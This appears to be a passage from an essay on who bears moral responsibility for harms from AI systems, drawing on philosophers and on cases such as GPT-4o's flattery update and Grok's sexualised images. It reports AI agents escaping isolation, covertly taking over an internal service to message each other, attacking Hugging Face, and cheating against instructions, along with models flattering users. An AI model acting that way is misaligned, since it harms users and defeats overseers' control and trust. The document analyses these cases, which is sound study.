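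Holding developers either fully responsible or not responsible at all seems too stark, because a developer can often foresee a kind of output without foreseeing any particular one. Anyone at Meta could have predicted that Muse Spark would give some voters outdated information, even if nobody there could have predicted that it would put Election Day on November 4.

Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss a 1928 American case in which a railway guard, helping a passenger onto a train, knocked a parcel of fireworks out of the passenger's arms. The explosion toppled some scales a good distance away, and they injured a woman waiting for a train. The majority found no liability because the guard didn't know what was in the parcel. OpenAI had more warning before the Hugging Face attack, because its staff had already caught agents getting around their isolation.

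In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. He points out that adults often can't give adequate reasons for their decisions, yet people still demand answers from them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, similarly draw on cognitive science to argue that people know and control less of their own behaviour than the usual theory of responsibility assumes. This is a good reply to Matthias, who asks for more foresight than anyone has, but it leaves open which of a company's many employees should be held responsible.

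Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Tigard's side of the debate, as well as Matthias's, treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, people have a legitimate excuse for the harm, so nobody deserves blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to one another what they did and why.
- In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain their decisions to citizens.
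- In an active responsibility gap, people don't realise that preventing the harm is their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the distinction is useful. OpenAI had a rule against flattery and researchers who worried about it, but no release test for it. This suggests that nobody had the job of stopping a flattering model, which is a gap in active responsibility. Someone may still have been culpable, since somebody decided which tests a model had to pass. The British visa cases involve public accountability, because the government relied on an outside organisation's voice recognition results.

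As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. First, a system should respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved with it, including those who design, regulate and use it. Second, for every significant action the system takes, at least one person should understand what the system can do and know that they may have to answer for that action. OpenAI probably failed the second condition in July 2026. Some of its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service to exchange messages, but the leaders who handled the alarm did not understand what this meant. The company itself had separated knowledge from authority, so the resulting gap does little to excuse it.

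### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for computer errors. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies them to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software contributed to fatal overdoses in the 1980s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the four obstacles for machine learning.

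One barrier to holding developers responsible is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that the errors considered inevitable change over time. Better tools can turn an unavoidable bug into a careless one, but machine learning has also added statistical errors that developers can present as nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin cancer detector that is right 94 percent of the time in tests. Its developers can dismiss each mistake as one of the expected 6 percent, and if accuracy falls later, they can call that a bug too. Confident wrong answers have become harder to excuse this way. After Gemini 4 Argon achieved a hallucination rate of 4 percent, other companies could still defend a rate of 50 percent as a trade-off for more right answers, but not as unavoidable.

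Blaming the computer can also obscure the developers' responsibility. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. Reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" invite this mistake, although the comparison fits the agents' behaviour far less well than it fit that of 1990s software.

Nissenbaum uses "ownership without liability" to describe companies that profit from software while disclaiming responsibility in terms of use that users accept with a click. OpenAI relied partly on such terms in its response to Adam Raine's parents, saying that users under 18 need a parent's consent. That rule does little to protect teenagers if the company doesn't check ages.

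The remaining barrier, "many hands", arises because the person whose act most directly leads to harm is often not the one who made the important decision. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes this problem in chatbots that give personal advice. Engineers, product designers, service providers, regulators and users all contribute, but none controls a particular answer, and each can point to the system's complexity to reduce their share of the blame.

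The table suggests how blame divides in some of the cases.

| Who | What they control | How far they are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Rewards, training data and tests | OpenAI's added a reward for thumbs-up ratings without a test for flattery. They share the blame for the missing test, but bear less for a release they didn't approve. |
| Raters | The choice between two answers | One who prefers a crisp but wrong election date bears little blame, because the company writes the guidelines and decides how to use the ratings. |
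| Managers | Release, staffing and deadlines | If the New Mexico filings are accurate, Meta's refused the parental controls their staff wanted, and bear most of the blame for that. |
| Deployers | Where a model appears and with what safeguards | X offered Grok's new image model to its users after assessing only the older one, so it shares the blame with xAI. |
| Benchmark makers | How a test scores wrong answers | Their right-or-wrong scoring encouraged guessing, but they didn't decide how any company trained its models. |
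| Users | What they ask for and how they use it | Those who had Grok undress strangers are fully to blame for doing so. A voter who trusted a wrong date isn't. |

Managers usually bear the most responsibility because they can see the test results and have the authority to stop a release. An engineer who hides a bad result from them would bear more than they do.

When many people contribute to a system, it is harder to find the cause of a failure, but Cooper and colleagues consider this a solvable technical problem. Two of the companies were satisfied that they had solved it. About a week after updating GPT-4o, OpenAI published an account of which changes had combined to make the model flatter people. xAI found the lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts by removing lines one at a time. Both companies did this after a public scandal, and outsiders still can't check most of what they found.

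### Why blame isn't a pie

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He rejects the idea that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. On his view, the blame users deserve for Grok's sexualised images does not reduce the blame xAI deserves.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. His example is a lorry driver who takes every care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but he owes the parents an explanation and some acknowledgement of his part in what happened.

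Each of Grok's sexualised images had at least two necessary causes, a user's request and a tool that fulfilled it. On Kiener's view, both the user and the people behind the tool are answerable for the whole image. So xAI may be right to sue users, but winning those cases would not reduce its responsibility to the women and children in the pictures. An apology from the @grok account doesn't meet that responsibility either, because a chatbot can't explain why people at xAI released the tool.

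Answerability is weaker than blame, which limits what Kiener's argument can prove. The lorry driver can fulfil his duty by truthfully saying that he did his best. An engineer at xAI who had argued for better filters could say the same, but the company as a whole could not, because it left the tool running for at least 11 days after it learned of the images. Kiener acknowledges that having so many responsible people is difficult to deal with in practice. If everybody owes an explanation, each person can wait for someone else to give it.

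### The purpose of a system

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, held that the purpose of a system is what it does, a maxim that can be applied to companies that regret their own results. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system exists to do something it constantly fails to do. In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) offers an everyday version of the maxim, which is to start by assuming that the machine is never broken and that its results are exactly what its designers wanted.

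Applied to AI, the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" would make every case in which a chatbot bluffs or flatters deliberate. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in April 2025 that the maxim leads to absurd conclusions, such as that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. The hospital tries to cure all of them, but cancer is hard to cure. *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025), a post on another blog, quotes his further complaint that people never use the phrase for obvious truths, such as that airlines exist to transport people. He says they save it for cynical claims, such as that the police must exist to tolerate crime because they are bad at solving it.

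Many readers defended the maxim. In a follow-up that May, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), Alexander said the most popular defence was the more modest idea that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, some hidden purpose may matter more. He agreed this was worth considering but still objected to the phrase.

OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o within days, so flattery was almost certainly not the update's purpose. It kept the March version, called GG, despite knowing that GG flattered people too. That decision doesn't make flattery GG's purpose, but it shows that OpenAI cared more about GG's other abilities than about removing the flattery sooner.

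The easier a known effect is to remove, the more a company's failure to remove it indicates about its priorities. A hospital that keeps losing patients because it has no cure gives little evidence of its priorities. Confident wrong answers are an intermediate case, because a developer can make a model guess less but will usually lose some right answers too. xAI could have switched off image editing in an afternoon, so the days it waited are stronger evidence of its priorities than a year of hallucinations is of OpenAI's.

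### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study the dangers of AI often sort them into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, the faulty system or the bad user. They added a third category, structure, for the conditions that made that step likely. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

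The categories of misuse, accident and structural causes are less useful for assigning blame, because most of the cases fit more than one and a company can usually choose a label that places the cause elsewhere. xAI describes the Grok images as misuse by "adversarial users". They were also an accident, if xAI is right that it never intended them. The company's safety team of two or three people was a structural cause.

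David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, has complained that "accident" is especially misleading because it hides recklessness. People call it an accident when a drunk driver hits a cyclist, even though the driver chose to take the risk. The Hugging Face attack was an accident in the sense that OpenAI didn't want it. The word is a much worse fit for the staff's advice on June 27 that the test could continue despite an alarm.

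Krueger's complaint doesn't apply to every unintended result. "Accident" seems the right word for Google's misplaced penalty on its model's written reasoning, because there is no sign that anyone at the company knew of it and ignored it.

### Competition as an excuse

Developers' most general defence is also structural. They argue that a company that slows down to be careful will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend a month on safety tests. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

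| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 5 | 2 |
| Developer skips the tests | 7 | 3 |

The developer does better by skipping the tests whatever the rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival tests, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival skips. Yet if both skip, each gets 3 instead of the 5 they would get if both tested. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would solve the problem by making testing the better choice in both cases. A government can impose that penalty, but the companies can't impose it on each other.

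Company leaders have asked for something like it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory uses a much stronger model to help build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules that serve their own interests. He may be right, but one would also expect such a plan from people caught in the situation in the table.

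Competition partly excuses a developer for skipping a precaution that takes so much time or money that a rival would quickly take the lead, but it hardly excuses skipping an easy one. Sharma and colleagues had put their sycophancy questions online in 2023, and OpenAI could have run such a test before the GPT-4o update with little risk to its position. Competition also doesn't explain why Meta's rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children.

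Developers sometimes add that if they didn't build a risky system, somebody else would. Kiener's discussion of causes contains a reply. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. If the second assassin was waiting in case the first lost his nerve, only the first is responsible for the death. A rival that would have released the same product is like the assassin who waits, and its existence doesn't excuse the company that went ahead.

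The companies also shape the competition they complain about, because rivals respond to their decisions about when to release models, which scores to advertise and how much to spend on the next training run. They can sometimes hold back without a law. When Amodei published his proposals, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which supports Amodei's argument that one company can't slow the whole field. But most of the harms in the cases came from a company's own products and tests, where its own caution would have made a large difference.

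Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also suggested in November that laboratories agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies that can negotiate such limits have some control over the race, so they bear some responsibility for how they compete.

### When a model disobeys

In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated even though their instructions prohibited it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. There are serious arguments both for and against the view that this disobedience lessens the developer's responsibility.

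One argument for holding developers less responsible when an agent disobeys their instructions is that they don't fully control it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents, noting that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them, which makes it hard to blame any one person. An instruction is also good evidence of what a developer wanted. xAI looked better because an employee had broken its rules than it would have if its managers had ordered the change, and a company whose agent breaks the rules seems to deserve similar credit. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the possibility that AI systems can deserve blame. If they can, a disobedient agent might take on some of the blame, as the employee did.

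The opposing view is that a model can't take on any blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that systems that generate text by predicting the next word lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, because they don't author or commit themselves to what they produce. The employee at xAI could have refused to change the prompt and can now answer for changing it. If a model can do neither, the blame has to stay with people.

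*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that, under the traditional rule for machines, people usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it doesn't. An agent that ignores its instructions isn't working as specified, so by this rule its developer bears more responsibility than if the agent had faithfully carried out a user's bad request.

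Even if models can deserve blame, Kiener's objection to treating responsibility as a pie still applies. A model's guilt would not reduce the guilt of the people who trained it. Its disobedience can, however, change which fault the developer committed. Disobedience is strong evidence that the developer didn't want the result, so it counts against purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the developer was careless.

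How much credit a developer deserves for forbidding harmful behaviour depends on what else it did. It deserves little if its training rewarded the behaviour it forbade. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for getting around restrictions, and in Vaid's experiments one sentence about the marking made cheating far more common despite the ban. A developer deserves more credit if its training supports the instruction and its tests show that models usually obey, and less once it has seen them disobey. After June 27, OpenAI could no longer reasonably rely on its agents to stay inside the test.
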